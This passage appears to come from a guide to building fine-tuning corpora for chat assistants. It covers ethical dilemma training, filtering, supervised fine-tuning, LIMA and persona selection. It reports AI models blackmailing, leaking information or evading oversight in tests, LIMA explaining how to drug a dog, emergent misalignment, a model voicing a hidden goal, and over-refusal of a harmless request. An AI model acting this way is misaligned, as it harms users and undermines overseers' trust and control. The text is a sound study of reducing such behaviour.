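| Dilemmas like the tests, with correct decisions | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with correct decisions and ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, enlarged | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

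Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their result fits that explanation but does not quite prove it. The temporary instruction also called for openness and deference to people, so the replies may have differed in attitude as well as in the amount of reasoning. Cutting every set to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples is unlikely to be the cause, but their length could still have differed. A stricter test would compare the same replies with and without the reasons.

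In another variant, the researchers trained the model on good replies preceded by a bad instruction to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals. This reduced misconduct further, presumably because the model learned to behave well even when its instructions encouraged misconduct. For a corpus about manner, the equivalent is a courteous reply to a user who is trying to start a fight.

### Three million tokens of advice

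The last row of the table describes a different kind of dialogue. Here it is the user who faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. The assistant only gives advice. Kutasov and colleagues produced these dialogues in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution into sections that separate prompts could cover.
2. For each section, they generated scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
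3. Claude drafted the prompt.
4. Claude reviewed the draft and improved it, following guidance like the advice on realism above.
5. Claude wrote a first reply under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude read the whole dialogue alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit that section as closely as possible.

The researchers used Sonnet 4 because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove. They then repeated the process, leaving out one step at a time. Without step 4, misconduct was 2%, which is within the margin of error, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that more realistic prompts helped. Without step 6, the final rewrite, it was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The researchers credit this step with a nineteenfold reduction, which implies about 1% with all steps included,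 although they report zero in the introduction to their post.

For anyone building a corpus, the most useful result here is that nearly all the improvement came from revising the first reply with the relevant paragraph of the guide at hand. Writing the first reply under good instructions was not enough. A team of human writers could work the same way, with one person drafting the reply and another revising it against the rule that applies.

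In the tests, the assistant itself is tempted and uses tools to act. The advice dialogues are unlike this, so their success on the tests is better evidence of a general change than the success of the imitation dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best in the overall category for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on either the small or the large set of imitation dilemmas. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that the imitation sets reduced blackmail but did not improve the results of the broader assessment.

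So a test that closely resembles the training data can give a good score to a model that has changed very little. Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on imitation dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

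Anthropic developed the models, used them to help write the training data, and designed and ran the tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that other developers may get different results, and that their tests cannot rule out harmful conduct in untested situations. The effect is large, and outside groups have no obvious reason to doubt its size, but the case would be much stronger if an independent group repeated the work on another company's model.

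The experiments also didn't measure the model's conversational manner. In the only complete dialogue published, which was chosen at random, a security specialist at a power company asks how much of the network its automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant sensibly declines to name a figure and explains what the decision depends on, but its reply also begins by praising the user, runs to more than 500 words and ends with an offer of further help. Training on many such replies might improve a model's ethics and could also make it tiresome to talk to.

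### Filtering and removing duplicates

In Beam's extended conversations, models played both the user and the assistant, continuing from the WildChat prompts for between one and 32 turns. Two models talking to each other can get stuck, so the researchers filtered the conversations by cutting each one at the first reply that repeated an earlier one word for word, or at the first follow-up message that a judging model considered unnecessary.

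They then removed several kinds of bad example. Some replies revealed the system prompt when the user had given no reason to. Others contained text that was not in English, the main language Reflection intended for Beam. The researchers also discarded replies in which the model guessed without admitting that it lacked current information or a tool it needed. Even a correct guess can be a bad example, because it trains the model to guess.

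For the safety dialogues, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a procedure much like Anthropic's. The researchers gave one model Reflection's safety policy and had it write several replies to each request. A judging model discarded replies that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the remaining replies so that their reasoning no longer read like a recital of the policy, and the researchers removed the policy before training. They repeated the process in rounds, adding prompts that had made the previous version misbehave.

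Removing bad actions from training transcripts does not necessarily remove their influence. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports on versions of Llama 3.3, an open model, fine-tuned on model-written transcripts of an assistant using tools. The model leaked information in test scenarios more often after training on transcripts that included harmful actions, and filtering those actions out did not meaningfully lower the rate. Blackmail stayed below 3% in every version, so the finding mainly concerns leaks. It is still a reason to check where transcripts came from, as well as what remains in them after filtering.

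Duplicates are a problem both within the corpus and between the corpus and the tests. Reflection kept at most three transcripts of each generated tool-use task, the same limit it had applied to the WildChat prompts. If a test question is also in the corpus, the test measures memory. Liu and colleagues removed anything that overlapped with their diagnostic problems or with the set reserved for scoring. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so a careful team also searches for questions with similar meanings.

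### Auditing what is left

An audit begins by measuring the composition of the corpus in more than one way, such as by demonstrations and by tokens. In the corpus for Beam's conduct copy, extended conversations make up 15% of demonstrations but 25% of tokens. Safety dialogues make up 1.6% of demonstrations but 0.18% of tokens, and examples about admitting ignorance make up 0.9% of demonstrations but 0.03% of tokens. If training gives every token equal weight, the token shares are the better guide to influence. The short examples may still be enough, since each makes a simple point, but the only way to find out is to test the trained model.

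Next, someone should look for habits that are harmless in a single dialogue but become annoying when repeated across many. Some of Beam's training tasks required the assistant to ask the user for missing details. After this training, the model began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and Reflection had to penalise this during reinforcement learning. A reviewer who reads dialogues one at a time could easily approve each of those questions. Counting how many replies in the whole corpus end with a question, open with praise or contain an apology takes a few minutes and can reveal such a pattern before training.

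People also need to check the facts, both to prevent wrong answers and because bad advice on one subject can affect a model's conduct on others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports the effects of training OLMo 3, a small open model, on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before this training, a judging model rated more than 95% of its answers to a set of 44 questions acceptable. Afterwards, a substantial share scored badly, including answers about the model's outlook and about everyday relationships. Because the training sets were made up of bad advice, the experiment doesn't show how many errors in an otherwise good corpus would have this effect.

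### A worked example

This example is constructed, including the replies. A user writes: "your garbage csv library is broken. says KeyError: 'name' on line 12 and there IS a name column, im looking right at it. 3 hours on this. just fix it". The user is rude and also mistaken, because the csv library is a standard part of Python and almost certainly works. Suppose that the style guide has six rules:

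1. Start with the answer or the likely cause.
2. If the user is mistaken, say so in the first two sentences, and describe the code, not the person.
3. Do not insult, mock or scold the user, or comment on their tone.
4. Give a step the user can take now.
5. State as fact only what you have good grounds for.
6. Refuse only if helping could cause harm.

A reviewer compares three candidate replies with these rules, one line at a time:

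| Reply | Line | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Forum answer | "The csv module isn't broken, you are." | Right about the module, but insults the user. Breaks rules 2 and 3. |
| | "There's obviously no key with that name." | Correct, and gives the cause. "Obviously" mocks someone who has spent three hours looking. Breaks rule 3. |
| | "Print the keys and read the docs before you post." | A useful step, as rule 4 requires, but it doesn't explain how, and it scolds. Breaks rule 3. |
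| Refusal | "I understand you're frustrated, but I can't continue if you use abusive language." | Comments on tone and withholds harmless help. Breaks rules 1, 3 and 6. |
| | "I also can't see your file." | True, but the error message is enough to suggest a cause. |
| | "Please consult a qualified developer." | Gives the user nothing to try. Breaks rule 4. |
| Curated reply | "The library is probably fine: this error means Python found no column called exactly `name`." | Gives the cause and corrects the mistake without blame. Meets rules 1, 2 and 3. |
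| | "The heading may have a capital letter, an extra space or an invisible character in it." | "May" leaves room for other causes, such as a file that uses semicolons between columns. Meets rule 5. |
| | "Just above line 12, add `print(list(row))`, with your own variable's name if it isn't `row`, and run it again." | Meets rule 4. Without the words about the variable, it would assume something the message doesn't show. |
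| | "That will list the column names exactly as Python reads them." | Tells the user what to look for. |

The forum answer contains more useful information than the refusal, so a reviewer checking only for accuracy would favour it. The refusal would pass if the reviewer checked only for insults. LIMA's minimum of 1,200 characters would exclude all three replies, including the good one. Reviewers cannot confirm the curated reply's claims about Python by reading the style guide, so someone has to make a file with a faulty heading, run the code and look at the output.

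## Training on the examples: what changes and how many are needed

Once the demonstrations have passed review, supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce replies like them. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how much a model learns from this training and how many examples it needs.

### One update, worked through

Training tries to reduce a number called the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

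L = −(1/T) × Σ log Pθ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The prompt x is everything before the reply, including any system prompt. The reply has T tokens, y₁, y₂ and so on, and Σ adds up one term for each. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model, with its current weights θ, gives to a reply token, given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it. The logarithm is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls further below 0 as the probability shrinks, so the minus sign makes the loss positive. The loss is small when the model already gives the reply's tokens high probabilities. Apart from the sign and the averaging, this is the sum from pretraining, applied only to the reply.

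Suppose a user asks why Python reports `KeyError: 'name'`, and the demonstrated reply is "Check the heading", which is three tokens long. Suppose also that, before training on this example, the model's most likely first tokens are "You", which would begin an insult, and "What", which would begin a sensible question about the file.

| First token of the reply | Probability before the update | Probability after |
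|---|---|---|
| "Check" (demonstrated) | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| "You" (start of an insult) | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| "What" (start of a useful question) | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Everything else | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. To reduce the loss, the update raises the score of the demonstrated token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. The table uses a step size of 1 and treats "everything else" as a single token. The same step raises the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.73 and that of "heading" from 0.20 to 0.55, and the loss for the whole reply falls from about 1.8 to 0.9.

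A real update is much smaller and averages over many demonstrations. It changes the scores only indirectly, by changing the weights, so a demonstration about one file can change how the model answers a question about another.

A real demonstration would also contain a fourth token to mark the end of the reply, and Zhou and colleagues added an end-of-turn token to do this. A model that learns to predict this token learns to stop, unlike the prompted model of 2021, which went on to write the user's next line.

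Training software normally excludes the user's tokens from the loss by giving them a special label, usually −100. These tokens still affect training, because the probability of every reply token depends on them, but the model isn't trained to write them. Developers want a model that can answer messages like "your garbage csv library is broken", not one that writes them. A corpus can therefore contain rude, misspelt and mistaken user messages without much risk, but the model is trained to reproduce any mistakes in the assistant's replies.

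Dividing by T gives every reply the same weight, whether it has 30 tokens or 1,800. Software often packs several short examples into one sequence and averages over all their reply tokens together, which gives long replies more weight. Checking which average the software uses helps predict whether a few short admissions of ignorance will influence the model.

### Learning rate, passes and mixture weights

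The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights. If it is too high, training can damage what the model learned in pretraining, and if it is too low, the model keeps responding as it did before. The sample settings in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* use a rate of 0.00002 and three passes through the corpus. For the 1,000 LIMA examples, Zhou and colleagues started at 0.00001 and reduced the rate to a tenth of that during training. They made 15 passes, each with about 31 updates of 32 examples.

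The researchers chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes through the examples, based on its answers to 50 prompts they had set aside. As training continued, the model became worse at predicting unseen Stack Exchange answers, but ChatGPT rated the model's replies more highly. The usual method of stopping when the loss on unseen text begins to rise would therefore have been misleading.

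Two papers differ on whether a team should collect new examples or repeat old ones. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two models on long worked solutions, with a fixed number of updates. Many passes over a small set gave better results on three difficult maths and science tests than fewer passes over a larger one. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends using up fresh examples first. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples reduced the loss on unseen examples by about 20% for a dataset on leasing and 8% for one on security, and model size made little difference to these percentages. But each model saw its examples once, so tripling the data also tripled the number of updates. The two papers also used different measures, test results and loss, and LIMA's results are a reason not to treat a lower loss as proof of better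 replies.

Mixture weights determine how often the software draws from each source. Doubling a source's weight is roughly like adding a second copy of it. A lopsided mixture can seriously harm performance. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model's score on a reasoning test fell from 36.9 to 2.8 after fine-tuning on a collection of language tasks. Many answers in such collections are very short, so the model may have lost the habit of working through a problem more than the ability to do it.

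Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model with 314 billion weights, describes a more careful way to choose the mixture of examples. The company first fine-tuned a preliminary model and looked for the kinds of task it failed at. It then generated examples aimed at those failures and started again from the pretrained model, fine-tuning it on the old and new examples together.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

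Zhou and colleagues built the LIMA corpus to test their "superficial alignment hypothesis", where "alignment" means turning a base model into an assistant. The hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format and manner to use with people. If this is right, a small number of good examples should be enough.

LIMA is a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, fine-tuned on the 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. Paid raters compared its replies to 300 prompts with those of other models as of April 2023. They judged LIMA's reply equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the most useful comparison today is with a second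 copy of the same LLaMA model, fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in a corpus called Alpaca. Raters preferred LIMA, although it had learned from about a fiftieth as many examples.

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's replies themselves. Half were excellent, and six failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, nine replies were excellent and four failed, so the model's manner carried over fairly well. But the two groups who wrote the training and test prompts had been in contact, which may have made the test somewhat easier.

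LIMA was weaker on requests that called for caution. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When one user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, the model recommended a drug and explained how to give it. The corpus had only 13 examples of refusal. Zhou and colleagues found that the model was more likely to respond unsafely when the user implied a malicious intention than when the user stated it.

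Adding conversations had a more striking effect. The original 1,000 examples each had one user message and one reply. In ten live conversations, 45.2% of the trained model's replies were excellent, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns. The researchers then added 30 longer dialogues and trained again from the base model. Excellent replies rose to 76.1%, and only one turn in 46 failed. Ten conversations is a small test, but the drop in failures is too large to be chance. In another experiment, adding as few as six examples enabled the model to write texts with a complex structure.

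Adding more examples of the same kind made no such difference. When the researchers trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness stayed level. Variety seemed to matter more. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples gave better results than training on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a how-to question. Thirty dialogues could help so much because they covered a situation missing from the other thousand examples.

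### Three examples in a prompt

If fine-tuning mainly selects a manner of answering, a prompt should be able to select it too. Lin and colleagues first examined what fine-tuning changes by having an assistant model answer 1,000 prompts and checking how the corresponding base model ranked the token at each position. The assistant's token was the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The rest were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the differences were greatest near the start of a reply.

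This is good evidence that the base model could have supplied most of the content. The remaining tokens may still matter, because at each position the base model was given everything the assistant had written up to that point. Most models will continue the opening "Thank you for asking! The" with an answer. Without that opening, the base model might have produced a list of further questions.

Lin and colleagues then wrote a 1,011-token prompt with general instructions and three styled examples, and compared prompted base models with their official chat versions. GPT-4 graded most of the answers from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded the rest, which concerned safety. The prompted version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the fine-tuned version. The largest Llama 2 model averaged 4.74 with the prompt, against 4.67 for its chat version. The smallest Llama 2 did slightly worse with the prompt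 than its chat version, 4.33 against 4.47, but it had scored only 2.90 without examples. Plain examples raised that score to just 3.18, so most of the improvement came from the style of the three examples.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that the same prompt did less well on a standard set of two-turn conversations graded from 1 to 10. With the prompt, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the released GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Most other models showed the same pattern, presumably because none of the prompt's three examples goes beyond one exchange. LIMA had the same gap before it was trained on its 30 dialogues.

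Zhao and colleagues also found that part of the prompt's apparent success came from how the software picked tokens. When the software always picked the most probable token, a base version of Mistral scored 6.52 on the first turn with no examples and 6.99 with the three. They then compared prompting and fine-tuning, using the same sets of three to 4,000 examples for both. On first turns, the two methods scored about the same when there were few examples, but fine-tuning improved more with larger sets and scored clearly higher on second turns.

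### Maths, multi-step questions and the final layer

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people or models judging which reply is better. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used tests with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on between 100 and 10,000 examples for maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Scores rose with the number of examples D, roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each model and task, so each doubling of the data multiplied the score by about the same factor. Scores had not levelled off within the range they tested, though they must eventually, since no score can exceed 100%.

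One experiment compared two copies of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself.

| Test | Measure | Trained on LIMA | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| School maths | Replies a judging model preferred | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | Correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions | Replies a judging model preferred | 20% | 57% |

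On maths, the judging model overwhelmingly preferred the replies that were usually wrong. Anyone looking only at preferences would have concluded that LIMA's examples had taught the model to do maths. This does not overturn the results of LIMA's own evaluation, which used human judges and mostly open-ended prompts, where a pleasant manner matters more, but it does show that those results are weak evidence of correctness.

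The researchers next had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets of 7,500 maths problems and 2,700 multi-step questions. It is less certain whether a model learns new skills from the extra examples or learns to reliably apply skills it already had.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to draw that line inside the model. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final layer converts the result into scores for the next token. They left everything else in a base model as it was and trained only this last step to match the probabilities of the official chat model. Whatever such a model gains, they argue, is a restyling of its output, because the layers that relate words to one another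 have not changed. These are their results for the smallest Llama 2:

| Test | Base model | Trained on LIMA | Three-example prompt | Only the final layer changed | Official chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harm score on dangerous requests (lower is better) | 3.84 | 4.63 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| School maths, correct | 3.7% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
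| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 42% | 41% | 66% | 68% |

Changing the last layer removed as much toxicity and harm as the official training did. Across this model and a larger one, it accounted for 78% of the improvement on the truthfulness test but only 58% of the improvement in maths, so maths had the largest share left for deeper changes to explain. In one published example, the restyled model correctly sets out a bill as $204 + $160 + $330 but gives the total as $894, while the chat model gives the correct total of $694. A count of changed tokens would give that one-digit difference the same weight as a change from "The" to "Therefore".

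The LIMA column shows that courteous examples cannot be relied on to prevent harm by themselves. After training on them, this small model became more toxic and more willing to help with dangerous requests. A plausible reason is that it learned to answer whatever it was asked, and 13 refusals were too few to teach it the exceptions.

### How much information fine-tuning adds

Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring it as a length. Given a model's weights θ, a task T and a target score δ, they define

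C(T, δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

The program may contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a small set of added weights. The hypothesis is then that, given the pretrained model, a short program is enough for many difficult tasks.

They found a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, with which Olmo3-32B, an open base model, answered 72.2% of school maths questions correctly. Without help, none of their three base models exceeded 29.6%. With a program of 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, Olmo3-32B reached 78.4%, and their largest programs hardly improved on that. A smaller model, SmolLM3, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best maths score.

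These figures are consistent with both views. Half a kilobyte is enough for much of the improvement because the ability is mostly there already, as Zhou and colleagues believed. The last few points can require vastly more, as Raghavendra and colleagues found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues are less persuaded by the final-layer test. Training that layer gave neither short programs nor high scores, and they see no reason to call something superficial only if a final layer can extract it.

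Their measure doesn't show how many demonstrations to collect. It counts only the finished program, after the model itself has compressed it, and leaves out all the data and trials used to find it. It is also an upper limit, since a shorter program may exist. None of the tasks tests tone.

### What levels off and what keeps improving

Taken together, the experiments suggest very different numbers for different goals:

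| Goal | Amount of data and effect |
|---|---|
| A recognisable assistant's manner | Three examples in a prompt, for a strong base model |
| Correct format for a new kind of task | Mostly learned by about 100 examples |
| Keeping up a conversation over several turns | 30 dialogues brought a large improvement |
| School maths and multi-step questions | Still improving at several thousand examples |
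| Repairing software | Improving up to about 48,000 examples |

The PALMS trials, where length and punctuation settled by about 60 samples, fit the same pattern. The last row comes from *SWE-Master* (2026), a report on training a model to do software tasks with tools. The model's success rate rose from 6.2% with no demonstrations to 57.8% with 60,000, and most of the gain came before 48,000. The model also took fewer steps per task, about 94 instead of 115.

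*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the quality and structure of worked solutions matter more than their number when training models to reason. It cites successes with as few as ten examples, and cases where adding more made the model worse. Small sets may be enough partly because newer base models have already trained on similar material. Motif 3's pretraining data, for instance, included question-and-answer pairs, reasoning examples and text resembling instructions. A few demonstrations can build on that earlier training, but the Llama 2 models probably had much less of it.

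A team can find out how many examples it needs by training on 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples and plotting separate curves for tone, correct answers and so on, since a single average score would hide which of them had stopped improving. If the curve for tone is flat, another hundred polite replies to simple questions will be a waste of money.

### The limits of imitation

In the three-token example, the update lowered the probability of both "You", which would have begun an insult, and "What", which would have begun a useful question. It lowered "You" more only because the model had assigned it a higher probability. If "What" had been more likely than "You", the update would have lowered "What" more. The demonstration contains only one good reply, so the loss can't distinguish other replies that are nearly as good from harmful ones.

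Changes to a single word show the same weakness. Suppose the curated reply says that the heading "may" contain an extra space. A model that ranks "might" highest there can have the same loss as one that ranks "must" highest, though only "must" would overstate the certainty.

Imitation also does little to teach a model to recover from its own errors. During fine-tuning, the model always predicts the next token from the preceding text of a demonstration. In use, it predicts from its own earlier output, so if the third sentence of an answer is wrong, it has to continue from a kind of text that is rare in a carefully written corpus. Zhou and colleagues report that a single unlucky choice of token could lead LIMA to a weak answer.

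Preference training supplies some of the missing information. People or a judging model compare two replies to the same prompt, and training favours the better one. InstructGPT's developers used such comparisons to train a separate model that gives each reply a score r. The difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(rB − rA))

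If the curated reply scores 3, a useful question scores 2 and an insult scores −2, people should prefer the curated reply to the question about 73% of the time and to the insult about 99% of the time. Unlike any single demonstration, the scores indicate how bad a reply is.

Reinforcement learning applies such scores to the model's own replies, so the model trains on its own mistakes and can find good answers that no writer thought of. But it also learns any errors in the scoring. A judge that scores maths highly for being confident and well presented will reward wrong answers.

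Most developers train a model on demonstrations to prepare it for reinforcement learning. Reflection did this with Beam, and *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, describes the same practice. After general fine-tuning, Motif Technologies trained six specialist copies of its model with reinforcement learning and a seventh, for software engineering, on demonstrations. It then used all seven as teachers for the general model. In this method, known as on-policy distillation, the general model generates the text and the teachers supply the probabilities it should have given to each token.

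A team that reviews several candidate replies to each message already has material for preference training. The forum answer and the refusal to the angry CSV user are useless as demonstrations, but the team can pair each with the curated reply as the worse of the two. If the better reply is always the longer one, the model may learn to write long replies.

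## How the examples draw on characters learned in pretraining

The 80 PALMS samples were a tiny fraction of GPT-3's training data, yet they changed its tone even on questions unlike any in the samples. Eighty samples are too few to teach a model how patient people write. One explanation is that GPT-3 had already learned this in pretraining, along with how rude people write, and the samples made it more likely to write like the patient ones. The superficial alignment hypothesis makes a similar claim about knowledge and format, whereas this explanation is about the speaker, meaning the kind of person whose words the model predicts when it writes the assistant's reply.

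### The persona selection model

Someone who has posted three sarcastic replies in a forum thread will probably make the fourth one sarcastic too. A model predicts the thread better if it picks up on this, so it learns during pretraining to track what each speaker is like. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A person who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the situation accounts for the difference.

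In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post written for Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present the view that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AI systems. They do not claim the ideas are original. In their view, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then refine one character, which they call the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. They distinguish the model from the character, as a reader distinguishes a novelist from the people in the novel. It can be useful to discuss what the Assistant wants or believes even if the model itself wants nothing.

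On this account, every demonstration is evidence about the Assistant, so a reviewer should ask what sort of person would have written the reply. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep its system prompt secret. "I do not have a system prompt" and "I'm sorry, I cannot disclose the contents of my system prompt" would both do that, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the lie would produce a character more willing to lie in general.

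They also predict that if the Assistant always responds eagerly to people who insult it, the model may infer that the Assistant is hiding its frustration and is therefore a little dishonest. They cite no experiment that tests this. If they are right, it helps that the curated reply to the angry CSV user goes straight to the cause of the error and never claims to be delighted to help.

### Selection as Bayes' rule

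Marks and colleagues describe training as an update to a probability distribution over characters, with the examples as evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of such an update:

P(s | D) = P(D | s) × P(s) / Σ P(D | s′) × P(s′)

Here, s is a possible speaker and D is the demonstration corpus. P(s) is the weight the base model gives that speaker before fine-tuning, and P(D | s) is the probability that the speaker would produce the corpus. The sum covers every possible speaker, so the new weights add up to 1.

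Suppose that only three kinds of speaker could answer the error question. All the starting numbers in this table are invented.

| Speaker | Weight before | Probability of producing the corpus | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous and accurate | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 19.9% |
| Courteous and plausible, but careless about facts | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 79.7% |
| Hostile | 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.00075 | 0.3% |

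The probability of the hostile speaker falls from 75% to about 0.3%. The ratio between the probabilities of the two courteous speakers stays at one to four, because each would be equally likely to produce these dialogues.

In reality, any particular set of dialogues is extremely improbable whoever the speaker is, but only the ratio matters, and here it is 900 to 1. If a courteous speaker is ten times as likely as a hostile one to produce each polite dialogue, and the dialogues are independent evidence, three dialogues give a ratio of 1,000 to 1. This would explain why three examples in a prompt were enough to give a strong base model an assistant's manner.

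A second corpus of the same kind would cut the hostile speaker's probability to less than one in 250,000 but leave the odds between the two courteous speakers at 1:4. To change those odds, a team needs examples that one of the two is more likely to write, such as an admission that the speaker doesn't know. If the accurate speaker is six times as likely as the other to write such an admission, a single example shifts the odds from 1:4 to 6:4. A second makes them 36:4, which gives the accurate speaker a probability of 90%.

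A real model has no list of three speakers, and training adjusts its weights in small steps without computing this formula. Marks and colleagues themselves think a strict version of the idea, in which fine-tuning only updates such a distribution, is somewhat too strong for the evidence. Selecting an accurate speaker also can't give a model knowledge it lacks. To adapt one of their examples, a novelist who believes water boils at 50°C will get the figure wrong even when writing a physicist's dialogue.

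### Bird names, blazers and paperclips

Some of the best evidence for the account comes from experiments in which training on a narrow task changed a model's behaviour elsewhere. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. A person who used those bird names would probably have lived at that time, so the result makes sense if the model had inferred what kind of person was speaking. The same reasoning could explain emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects.

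Chatbots also sometimes behave like characters that nobody trained them to be. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine business, offered to deliver a customer's goods in person and said it was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". That is a stock goal for AIs in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training had encouraged it.

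Some human-like behaviour has a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic trains for it directly. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement for general readers, says that the company trains Claude to respond warmly and with empathy. It also says that human-like behaviour is the default and that Anthropic wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. Because warmth is trained directly, warm replies are weak evidence for the account, and the blazer example is better evidence.

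A critic of the longer post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code mean no harm, so if training on such code had left a model harmless, that would also have fit character selection. One of the post's authors replied that the code in the experiment was too blatant to pass for honest mistakes. The critic wasn't persuaded about the code but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away. The critic suggested making surprising predictions in advance, which would be stronger evidence than more examples collected afterwards.

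### Evidence from inside the model

Each layer of a model turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can break these down into features, patterns that tend to appear when the text involves a particular concept. Marks and colleagues report that a feature for inner conflict in Claude 3 Sonnet was active both when the Assistant faced an ethical dilemma and when the model processed stories about people facing one. Strengthening features for sarcasm or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) made the Assistant sarcastic or sycophantic. Lu and colleagues found a pattern that tracks how assistant-like the current speaker is. The same pattern exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

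If characters come from pretraining, base models should already represent emotions. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested this with 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it and 96 neutral scenes on the same subjects. Keeman ran all the scenes through three small base models and their fine-tuned versions. A simple classifier could separate the emotional scenes from the neutral ones almost perfectly using the activations of any of the six models. A base model therefore probably represents the person with the CSV error as upset before any demonstration shows it how to respond. But recognising a feeling is a much smaller ability than keeping up a character, so this result gives the persona account only limited support.

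Marks and colleagues warn that the features researchers can interpret may mostly date from pretraining, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Some features appear only after later training. In one study, Minder and colleagues found that these made up less than 1% of the total. They often concern refusals or replies to false information, so even a small share could matter a lot to a developer.

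### Tracing traits through pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tried to find when such patterns form, using 17 copies of the small OLMo-3 model saved at different points in its pretraining. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, humour and impoliteness. Impoliteness covered rude, dismissive, condescending and brusque behaviour, close to the manner of the bad-tempered forum.

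They extracted each trait in four steps:

1. They wrote pairs of opposite descriptions of a character called Alex. In one pair, Alex either has no patience for pleasantries or takes great care over people's feelings.
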